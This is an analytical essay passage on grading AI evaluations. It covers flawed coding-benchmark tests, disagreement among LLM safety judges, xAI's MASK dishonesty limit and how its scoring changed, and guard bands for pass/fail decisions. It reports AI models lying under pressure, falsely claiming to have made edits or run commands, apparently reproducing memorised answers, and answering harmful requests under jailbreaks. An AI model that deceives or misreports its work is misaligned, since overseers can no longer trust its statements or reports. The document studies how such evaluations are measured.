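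Passing a flawed problem can be a sign that a model was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details about a later version of the software, which suggests that it reproduced the answer from its training data.

The tests also accept bad code. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for half of the 500 problems. They reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

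Some of those rejections are debatable. One new test rejects 25 patches because they fail when a database password is a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues consider this part of the requirement, but another reviewer might say the test checks for something that isn't in the task description. Earlier work cited in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had found that weak tests overstated performance by only 2.3%. Under the *SWE-ABS* tests, scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, so the estimated overstatement depends heavily on how hard the auditor looks for faults.

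OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

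The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but only 72.6% of its tasks were sound, even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks. At least some of the models' passes must therefore have come from broken tasks.

Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of error, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It used an LLM judge to review patches for 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Based on the judge's verdicts, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. These figures are uncertain because Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and its judge may be wrong too. If they are right, an agent that truly solves 10% of the tasks would score 15%, and one that truly solves 90% would score 69%. The tests would overstate the success rate of any agent that solves less than 26% of the tasks and understate it for any that solves more.

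### When people read the code

METR has twice compared unit tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the project maintainers' own tests. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions in full and judged that none was good enough for the project to use unchanged.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample for this comparison is very small. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

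In METR's much larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

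The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. They were reviewing old problems without their usual software checks, but the result still suggests that a second reviewer would often reject a patch that the first had accepted. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. Approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

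The maintainers rejected some of those patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and these rejections matter in a test of dangerous abilities. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which would hardly matter to someone using an agent to write an attack. The maintainers' standard is suitable for judging whether an agent can replace a developer, but using it in a safety test could make a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

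METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid one on only one problem. METR counted only problems on which the tests had actually rejected a correct solution, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted problems whose tests could reject one, mostly among those that models kept failing.

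### Safety judges on borderline answers

Graders can't identify harmful replies by running a program, so they have to decide what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 replies, 520 from each of two Llama models made by Meta. The first author had also labelled every reply, marking 48 as harmful. The table compares four of the graders with those labels.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Other replies flagged (of 992) | Total flagged |
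|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies, the closest total to the human annotator's 48, but the annotator had marked only 13 of them. Its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. A tester who compared only overall rates would choose the grader that agreed least with the annotator on individual replies.

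All eight graders cleared the same 918 replies and flagged the same ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked. A grader's flag rate would be 1% if it flagged none of the disputed replies and 12% if it flagged them all.

Suppose both models had to give harmful replies "less than 5%" of the time. Llama-2 would pass by the human labels, at 4.2%, but Llama-3 would fail at exactly 5%, with 26 harmful replies out of 520. Both would pass by the HarmBench classifier's labels, Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%. Llama-2 would pass by OpenAI Moderation's labels, at 3.5%, and Llama-3 would fail at 7.7%.

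These differences have two main causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news, perhaps because it defines harm more narrowly. One request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates, which the classifier treated as parody while two other graders flagged it for violence. OpenAI Moderation's false alarms look more like mistakes. The tool flagged 32 Llama-3 replies that were apparently refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

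The results also show that a judge's error rates can change from one model to the next, which is a second problem for the Rogan–Gladen formula. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful replies but only ten of Llama-3's 26. It also wrongly flagged six of Llama-2's other 498 replies. If a tester used the Llama-2 rates to correct the classifier's 1.9% for Llama-3, the result would be 0.9%, even further from the human figure of 5%.

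The human labels are one person's opinion, and Wan and colleagues don't treat them as the truth. Another annotator who disagreed on a single label could have moved Llama-3 across the limit.

Other studies usually report agreement between graders as Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two judges each flag a random 8% of replies, both will clear most replies, so they will agree on about 85% of them, but κ will be zero.

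*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma gave the same safety verdict as other judges on 85% of replies in the operational misuse category, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.02. On violence and extremism, its κ for safety was 0.64. Judges agreed most on whether a reply to a request about violence was a refusal, with κ around 0.9. A κ from one category or question is therefore a poor guide to how well judges will agree on another.

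Agreement with people can also look better than it is. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on the safety of models that act as mental-health counsellors, compares an LLM judge with two experts on 100 conversations. Agreement rates were 78% to 87%, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.39. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,442 human-verified labels for replies to jailbreaks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Jailbreaks can produce garbled replies unlike those the judges learned from, so a judge that works well on ordinary replies may fail on these.

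Automated graders can differ on whether a result is within a limit even when they agree on which models are safer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same answers, although the overall trends were similar under each. With a limit of 15%, the answers would have passed under only one of the three.

Researchers sometimes handle disagreement between judges by removing the disputed replies. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses seven judges, whose overall agreement (κ) was about 0.23. To get cleaner labels, it keeps only replies that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. This makes sense for comparing judges on clear cases, but the removed replies are the ones that decide whether a model near the threshold passes or fails.

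### Changing only the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the wording of the judge's prompt and kept the replies, the judge model and the definition of harm the same. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under 12 different prompts. For DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

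Zhang deliberately varied whether the prompts asked the judge to assess each claim in a reply separately and whether they told it that it was an expert. These differences mattered less than the exact phrasing. Among prompts that matched in both respects, DeepSeek V3's rate still differed by up to 20 points. For example, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher rates for most models than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", though other words in the prompts differed too.

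GPT-4.1's rate varied much less, from 3.2% to 5.2%, but that range includes the 5% limit used in earlier examples. Under a limit of "less than 5%", it would pass with seven of the prompts and fail with four. With the remaining prompt, its rate rounded to 5.0%, so the verdict would depend on the next decimal place.

Copyright requests had the largest swing, almost 40 points averaged over the six models. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The swing for chemical and biological requests was only 4.3 points, but their average rate was 5.5%, so even a swing that small could change a verdict. Zhang had no human labels and couldn't determine which prompt was most accurate.

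The cutoff can also change the measured rate of harmful replies. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one judge scored replies from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The cutoff made little difference for another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were at the two ends of the scale.

### Whether automation removes discretion

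Automation removes some of the discretion that the New York teachers had. A teacher could see that a paper had 63 points and needed 65. An LLM judge that scores each reply separately isn't given the running total, so it can't score a reply more leniently because that reply would decide the verdict.

But people still write the grading rule and the judge's prompt, and choose the judge model and the cutoff. A generous prompt affects every reply in the test, unlike a generous teacher, who affected only the papers he or she marked. The prompt can also affect many tests, because researchers copy each other's prompts. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted an earlier definition or left the judge to define harm.

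Outsiders can examine an automated grader's discretion more easily than a person's. Anyone with the saved replies can repeat the grading under a different prompt and count how many verdicts change. At one minute each, a person would need about 480 hours to make the 28,812 judgments in Zhang's main experiment. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the prompt, the model version and the cutoff, and consider reporting results from more than one grader. Even with these details, an exact repeat is possible only while the same version of the grader remains available.

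Even after fixing the prompt, the tester must decide how to handle unreadable judgments. Zhang excluded 4.6% of the judgments because the judge's output was not in a readable format. The study's main conclusions held when Zhang handled these cases in other ways, but in a test with a 5% limit, the verdict could depend on whether the tester drops the affected replies, counts them as harmless or asks a person to read them.

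## When a developer grades its own model against its own limit

The company that made an AI model often chooses the judge's prompt, the cutoff and how to treat unreadable judgments. It may also set the limit and decide whether to release the model. New York's teachers had less control, because the state set the exams and the marking rules.

xAI is a useful case because it published a numerical limit and then a year of scores on MASK, the honesty test that the limit referred to. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be to its advantage, then asks about the same subject in a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and finally compares the answers. xAI (2025) placed its limit, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2", under loss of control, because a tendency to deceive may make that outcome more likely.

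The table gives the scores from the model cards, the documents in which xAI describes each new model and its test results.

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Below one half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Yes |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | No |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% | Yes |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% | No |
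| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | MASK | 49% | Yes |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | MASK | 46% | Yes |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% | Yes |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | Limit no longer in force |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Limit no longer in force |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the framework containing the limit have the same date, 20 August 2025, and customers were already using Grok 4. xAI could therefore have known, when it published the limit, that its main model met it by seven points. An existing model is a natural reference point, but a limit chosen this way may reflect what the company has already built more than what is safe.

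### A release above the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. On 1,000 questions, that is 719 lies, while the limit allowed at most 499. Neither rounding nor sampling error can explain a gap that large.

xAI released the model anyway. It suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every request that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited. It also wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", since the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. The card doesn't mention the limit. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI had not directly acknowledged the violation, and questioned what analysis of loss of control would leave out coding agents.

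Elsewhere in the card, xAI says it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because customers can use the model for general chat. Yet it set the MASK result aside because it expected such use to be rare. Both claims can be true, but together they mean that no MASK score would have stopped the release.

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, later built FalseClaimBench, which tests whether a coding agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 84%, where a higher score means fewer false claims.

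xAI has a better defence in the wording of its framework, which describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize" and expects to adjust them over time. On that reading, xAI broke no promise. But the sentence that sets the limit applies to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. If xAI had written such an exception on 20 August, it would have been part of the rule. On 26 August, with the score known, it was a decision about one product.

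### Which version of the model counts

A limit on "the dishonesty rate" is ambiguous when a model has more than one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives four rates for the same model, depending on whether it reasons before answering and whether its system prompt (the standing instructions given before every conversation) tells it to be truthful.

| Grok 4 Fast | No honesty instruction | With honesty instruction |
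|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

Both reasoning versions pass and both non-reasoning versions fail. The limit doesn't specify which versions it covers. A strict reader would require every version on sale to pass, while a lenient one might accept a pass by the best or most common version. xAI recommended that developers who care about truthfulness turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

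It is unclear which column describes the product. xAI writes that it uses the system prompt to instruct Grok 4 Fast to be honest, but a few paragraphs later it writes that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception. The first statement closely matches one in the Grok 4 card, so xAI may have copied it from there. If the second is correct, Grok 4 Fast was also an exception to the framework, in which xAI wrote that it directly instructs its models not to deceive.

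The instruction also affects comparisons between models. xAI used the honesty instruction in Grok 4, and the model's 43% dishonesty rate appears to include the effect. Grok 4 Fast's rate is slightly higher than that without an honesty instruction, at 47%, but about half of it with one, at 21%.

For Grok 4.1, xAI tested both versions with the system prompt customers would get, which removes this ambiguity. Both passed, although this time the reasoning version was less honest. xAI reported that honesty training had lowered the model's rate of lying, but gave no figure from before the training. The same card lists Grok 4's rate as 43%, lower than that of either version of Grok 4.1.

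### What the rate is a share of

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by so little that, apart from sampling error, the verdict could depend on how xAI defined the rate. xAI counts a lie only when the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, then divides the number of lies by all the questions. The total therefore includes questions on which the model had no consistent belief, where by this definition it could not have lied. A tester could instead leave those questions out:

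rate among questions with a belief = published rate / (1 − share of questions without one)

Suppose Grok 4.1 Thinking lied on 490 of 1,000 questions and had no consistent belief on another 50. Excluding those 50, its rate would be 490 out of 950, or 51.6%, and it would fail. The table shows how many questions without a consistent belief would raise each passing score to one half.

| Model | Published rate | Share without a belief that brings it to one half |
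|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 46% |

For Grok 4.1 Thinking, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, because xAI's 49% is a rounded figure. None of the cards gives the actual share, so an outsider can't tell which models would have failed under the other definition.

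xAI did not choose its denominator to rescue Grok 4.1. It had published the definition with Grok 4's results, on the same day as the limit, and kept it. Dividing by all questions also makes sense if the aim is to estimate how often the model lies across the whole test. Its weakness is that it rewards confusion. A model with consistent beliefs on only 45% of the questions would pass even if it lied on every one of them. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI calculates the honesty score as one minus the dishonesty rate, so a question on which the model had no consistent belief counts as honest.

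The choice of questions can affect a result as much as the choice of denominator. In the same card, xAI disclosed a mistake in its earlier tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. The Grok 4 card had described thousands of requests in six languages and reported an answer rate of 0.00, but xAI later realised that those results came from the English prompts alone. On the full set, the answer rates for plain requests were 0.07 for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 0.05 for Non-Thinking. xAI warned that these were not comparable with the earlier results.

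A mistake like this can easily reverse a verdict. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but answers 6% of those in five other languages, and the full test has the same number of requests in each language. An English-only test would report a 0% answer rate, while the full test would report 5%, which fails a limit of "less than 5%". The mistake doesn't show that any model broke xAI's 5% limit, which covered only biology and chemistry questions. xAI deserves some credit for disclosing the mistake, since it may have made earlier models look safer than they were, and outsiders could hardly have found it in a private set of prompts.

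The description of the jailbreak tests also changed. For Grok 4, xAI added jailbreaks to the same requests and checked whether the model refused. For Grok 4.1, it measured whether jailbreaks made the model answer requests that it "previously would have refused". That may explain why Grok 4.1 Thinking has a lower rate with a user jailbreak (0.02) than without one (0.07). If the 0.02 includes only newly answered requests, it is in addition to the 0.07.

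### When role-play stops counting as lying

xAI (2025) repeated the limit of one half in the framework it updated on 30 December, but then began to change the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the 27% comes from "a modified version" of MASK, and xAI doesn't describe the modification. It gives 43% for Grok 4 in the next column and concludes that the new model is "significantly more honest".

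That conclusion depends on whether xAI retested Grok 4. The 43% is the same as in August 2025, which suggests xAI copied it. But Grok 4's score on a virology test in the same set of documents changed from 0.60 to 0.55, so xAI revised at least one of the old results. If xAI copied the 43%, the comparison mixes two versions of the test. If it ran the modified test on Grok 4 and got 43% again, the modification made little difference for that model.

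xAI sold Grok 4.20 in two modes but tested only one of them on MASK. The other used several agents working together, and xAI explained that the test's system prompts would interfere with the agents' own instructions. The limit covered deployment in general, and the framework had no rule for a product that the test couldn't measure.

The xAI (2026) framework, in effect since 30 June, doesn't mention MASK. It requires a "margin of security" without giving its size. Two weeks later, the Grok 4.5 card introduced MASK-Rectified, a version that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The dishonesty rate was 0.67%, and SpaceXAI described it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

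There is a good reason for the new rule. xAI defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker knows to be false and intends others to believe. If a user asks for a story and the villain claims that the earth is flat, nobody is deceived. But suppose a company tells the model to act as its spokesman and deny that a product is faulty. The model knows it is playing a role, but a customer who reads the denial may believe it. The rule keeps graders from counting fiction as a lie, but it gives them new discretion to decide whether role-play like the spokesman's is "obvious", and whether it matters who finds it obvious.

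The change also can't raise the count of lies, only lower it. SpaceXAI doesn't mention looking for lies that the old grading missed, such as misleading answers that never explicitly contradict a belief.

The fall from 49% to 0.67% can't be divided between the new rule and the new model. If Grok 4.5 lied in a share r of its answers under the old rule, and the new rule excused a share s of those lies, then:

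0.67% = r × (1 − s)

The published lying rate of 0.67% is consistent with the new rule having a large effect or none. If Grok 4.5 behaved just like Grok 4.1 Thinking, the new rule excluded 98.6% of its lies. If it lied in only 10% of answers under the old rule, the new rule excluded 93% of them. If it lied in only 0.67% under the old rule, the new rule had no effect. Grok 4.5 would have failed the old limit only if the new rule excluded at least 98.7% of its lies, which seems like a lot but is possible if most of the questions ask the model to play a part.

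Even this calculation assumes that the questions stayed the same, but SpaceXAI describes them only as "derived from MASK". A result of 0.67% would mean 6.7 lies in 1,000 questions, so the new set may have a different size, or SpaceXAI may have averaged several runs. None of these cards reports one model's score under both rules, which would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

Nothing in these documents shows that xAI changed the grading in order to pass. Grok 4.1 had already passed under the old rule, and by the time MASK-Rectified appeared, no numerical limit remained. The earlier change, for Grok 4.20, came while the limit was in force, but without a description of it, outsiders cannot judge its purpose or effect.

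SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a MASK rate of 1.90%, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI revised the card five days after publication and listed MASK among the corrected results, but the list of changes doesn't give the earlier figure. A rate of 1.90% would easily have passed the 2025 limit of 50%. But that limit was set for a test on which models scored between 43% and 72%, and on the new scale it would exclude almost nothing. A developer that changes how it grades a test therefore has to set the limit again.

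### Treating an unclear result as a crossing

xAI treated 49% as a pass, as the wording of its limit allowed. OpenAI has sometimes put the burden of proof the other way round. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that calls for extra safeguards, as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and it designated the model Critical the following month.

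This approach reduces false passes but increases false fails. OpenAI can tolerate more false fails because crossing the threshold leads to stronger safeguards and not necessarily to a ban, and it released both models. Under xAI's 2025 limit, a model that failed was not supposed to be deployed at all, which gives a developer a stronger reason to look for an exception.

A precautionary rule still leaves discretion, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger. Suppose a model fails at a cyberattack in all ten attempts. With 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. One developer might accept that as enough, while another might want a hundred failures in a row, which would lower the upper bound to 3%.

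Anthropic has relied partly on staff surveys and expert judgement for capabilities on which its models scored too near the top of the tests for the results to be informative. This is reasonable when no harder test exists, but a survey also needs a grading rule. If a developer asks 20 engineers whether a model could replace a junior researcher and four say yes, the model has crossed the threshold if one yes is enough, but not if a majority is required. If the developer then interviews only those four to check that they understood the question, the interviews can only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

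### The argument for applying the number strictly

The case for holding a developer to its published number can be set out in four steps:

1. A limit constrains a developer only if the developer accepts the result on both sides of it.
2. People with a stake in a result tend to grade towards the result they want, often without noticing.
3. A developer that grades its own model has a stake in the result, and once it knows the score, it can see which choices would change the verdict.
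4. The developer should therefore fix the grading rule, including any exceptions, before it knows the score.

If a developer releases every model that passes a test and finds a reason to release every model that fails, the test has no effect on what it releases. xAI seems to have done this, since Grok Code Fast 1 and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast both scored above its limit of one half and still went on sale. But if xAI held back a model because of its score, it might never have published a card for that model. It may also have trained some models further until they passed, which would mean that the limit had worked. The published cards therefore can't show that the limit never prevented a release.

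Good evidence from other fields, such as the New York exams and the pollution audits in Gujarat, supports the claim about drift towards leniency. No comparable study exists of AI developers, who publish too few results for anyone to measure bunching. An AI company's staff may also have a stake in caution, because they would share the blame for a disaster. Drift is therefore plausible among AI developers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

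Fixing the grading rule in advance may not be enough, because the developer still has to apply it to unclear replies. In New York, the bunching disappeared only once outsiders did the marking. The evidence supports giving the grading to someone without a stake in the result at least as strongly as it supports fixing the rule.

The argument for applying a limit strictly is about whether the limit has any effect, not whether it is set at the right level. A developer could apply "less than 1 out of 2" perfectly and still release a model that lies on 49% of the test's questions.

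### The case for overall judgement

One objection to strict limits is that the test may measure the wrong thing. If MASK counts harmless fiction as lying, holding back a model over its score would deprive customers of a useful product without improving safety. A defender of strict limits can accept this and still object to questioning the test only after a model has failed it. The developer can correct the test and set a new limit for the next model. It should also apply its doubts to the models that passed. If the test misses some kinds of lies, the 43% for Grok 4 is as doubtful as the 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1.

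Waiting until the next model to fix a flaw in the grading can be expensive, and sometimes the flaw is obvious. Few people would want a company to withhold a medical model because the grading program had a typing error. Such mistakes are easy to distinguish from discretion because people with opposite interests would agree about them. But reasonable people disagree about whether acting as a company's spokesman counts as lying, so a developer should not settle that question alone after seeing the score.

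A limit also stops separating one new model from another once they all score above it. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, while human experts score 22.1%, according to xAI's earlier cards. If the limit were set at the level of human experts, Grok 4.6 would count as dangerous, and so would Grok 4, a year earlier. xAI has also argued that such a score shows a model is more capable of enabling weapons development, but not necessarily that it poses a greater risk, since safeguards may prevent misuse.

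Capability tests often saturate because models reach the scores that were meant to signal danger. If a developer stops relying on a test once its models reach those scores, the test could never have shown that a model was dangerous. A defender of strict limits would treat the model as having crossed the limit until a harder test shows otherwise. This is fair if crossing the limit means adding safeguards, but much harder to justify if it means a ban, because a multiple-choice virology test can't show that a model would help anyone build a weapon.

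The most persuasive objection is that a model's users, its safeguards and the results of other tests also bear on the risk, and it would be odd to ignore them because one score is above or below a limit. The 2026 framework takes this view and provides for experts to attack the model and check other tests' findings.

How much this helps depends on which verdicts the outside evidence is allowed to overturn. For example, a developer could supplement the 200-prompt test, which has a limit of "less than 5%", with an expert review that is right 80% of the time, independently of the test.

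| Role of the review | False pass, if the true rate is 6% | False fail, if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 23% | 28% |
| May overturn passes only | 5% | 42% |
| May overturn fails only | 38% | 6% |
| Replaces the test's verdict | 20% | 20% |

Expert review that can only overturn passes cuts false passes by nearly four-fifths, while review by equally good experts that can only excuse fails raises false passes by two-thirds. In its Grok Code Fast 1 decision, xAI excused a fail using evidence from outside the score. For serious dangers, a reasonable compromise is to let outside evidence turn a pass into a fail freely, but a fail into a pass only on grounds that the developer published beforehand.

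This compromise needs a published limit so that outsiders can tell whether a judgement agreed with the score. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 is below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and refers readers to its framework for them. The June 2026 framework mentions thresholds but gives no values, so a reader can't tell how close the model came or whether a threshold has moved. The 2025 limit allowed an outside critic to compare Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9% with one half and ask xAI for a reason, although it did not stop the model's release.

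## Guard bands and decision rules that allow for error

Grok 4.1 Thinking met xAI's limit of 50% with a dishonesty rate of 49%, although random error in a test of that size could easily exceed one percentage point. Laboratories that test physical products often get results this close to a limit. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires any laboratory that reports a pass or fail to define its decision rule and account for the risk of a wrong verdict. The laboratory must normally also agree the rule with the customer. ILAC, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, describes the main options in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

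### Simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection

Under simple acceptance, a product passes if its measured value is within the limit, however close. If the measured value is exactly at the limit and errors in both directions are equally likely, the true value has a 50% chance of being beyond it. OIML calls this rule "shared risk" because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong verdicts.

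UKAS accepts this rule only with a cap on the measurement uncertainty. In one of its examples, a vehicle with a weight limit of 2,200 kg passes if its measured weight is below the limit and the 95% uncertainty is no more than ±100 kg. UKAS calls the verdict "worthless" if nobody considers the uncertainty at any stage.

Under guarded acceptance, a product has to pass by a margin. For a maximum:

acceptance value = limit − guard band

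guard band = z × u

Here u is the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the measurement error. The multiplier z depends on the chance of a false pass that the tester will tolerate, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance if errors follow a normal distribution. When the limit is a minimum, the tester adds the guard band instead of subtracting it. The table gives some common choices from ILAC, converted into multiples of u.

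| Guard band | Highest chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1.66 × u | 5% |
| 2 × u | 2.5% |
| 3 × u | 0.16% |
| 6 × u | Less than one in a million |

Guarded rejection moves the pass/fail threshold in the other direction. A product fails only if its result is beyond the limit by at least the guard band, so a fail is strong evidence that the product's true value is beyond the limit.

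A tester can use both rules at once, which leaves an inconclusive zone around the limit. ILAC splits this zone at the limit into a "conditional pass" and a "conditional fail". In a UKAS example with a maximum pressure of 120 kilopascals, a product passes up to 120, fails above 130 and needs a retest in between. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* does not specify what to do after an inconclusive result.

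### Speeding tickets and drug tests

Traffic police use guarded rejection. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed, and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only for a reading of 107 km/h or more.

If they issued a ticket for every reading above 100, a driver doing 99 would get one 31% of the time. With the guard band, that driver almost never gets a ticket, but a driver doing 105 avoids one 83% of the time.

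The uncertainty is itself an estimate, and a poor estimate calls for a wider guard band. OIML illustrates this with nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals, so inspectors allow up to 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory measures ten prepared samples and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. If that figure were exact, a guard band of 1.645 × 0.20, or 0.33, would be enough for the laboratory to be 95% sure of a violation. Because the figure comes from only ten measurements, the multiplier rises to 1.83 and the band to 0.37, so the laboratory treats a sample as suspect if it measures 2.37 or more.

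Police and drug inspectors guard against false fails because they are accusing someone. A safety test should usually use guarded acceptance, because the developer should have to show that its model is safe. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it added safeguards to models it could not show were below a danger level.

### At most four answers in 200

Suppose the developer with the 200-prompt test wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a model whose true answer rate is 5% or higher. At a true rate of 5%, the standard uncertainty is:

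u = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points

The guard band is 1.645 × 1.54, or about 2.5 points, which puts the acceptance value at 2.5%, or 4.9 prompts. The model can therefore answer at most four prompts (2%) instead of nine. An exact calculation gives the same cutoff, because a model with a true rate of 5% answers four or fewer prompts 2.6% of the time, but five or fewer 6.2% of the time.

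An evaluator would need to see a model answer at least 16 prompts (8%) to be 95% confident that it is at or over the limit. Any count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive.

| True answer rate | Pass (0–4) | Inconclusive (5–15) | Fail (16 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| 4% | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 3% | 93% | 4% |
| 6% | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| 10% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

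The test can reliably identify a model that is very safe or far over the limit, but for a model between 4% and 6% it nearly always ends without a verdict. Simple acceptance gives a verdict every time, which hides how often the evidence is inconclusive.

More prompts narrow the inconclusive zone. A model with a true rate of 2% needs about 260 prompts to have at least an 80% chance of a guarded pass, while a model at 4% needs about 2,700. With fewer than 59 prompts, even a model that refuses everything can't pass, because a model with a true rate of 5% would refuse them all more than 5% of the time.

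An inconclusive result is a good reason to add prompts, provided the tester pools the new results with the old ones. But each additional check of the pooled results adds another chance of a false pass. If the tester checks after 200, 400 and 600 prompts and accepts a 5% risk of a false pass each time, a model exactly at the limit will pass about 10% of the time. Accepting a risk of about 1.7% at each check keeps the overall risk below 5%.

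### Whether 49% is below one half

The same method applies to xAI's limit if the 1,000 MASK questions are a sample of all the situations in which a model might lie. Near 50%, the standard uncertainty is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The guard band is 2.6 points, so a model passes at 47.4% or less and clearly fails at 52.6% or more.

Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% is inconclusive, and the non-thinking version's 46% passes. Among the scores xAI published for the original MASK, only the 49% clearly changes verdict. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, at 47%, passes unless its unrounded score was just above 47.4%. The models that scored 63% and 71.9% fail under any of these rules.

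A larger test could settle the question, but it would have to be very large. For a model with a true rate of 49% to have an 80% chance of a guarded pass, the number of questions would have to be:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.49 × 0.51)) / 0.01]² ≈ 15,450

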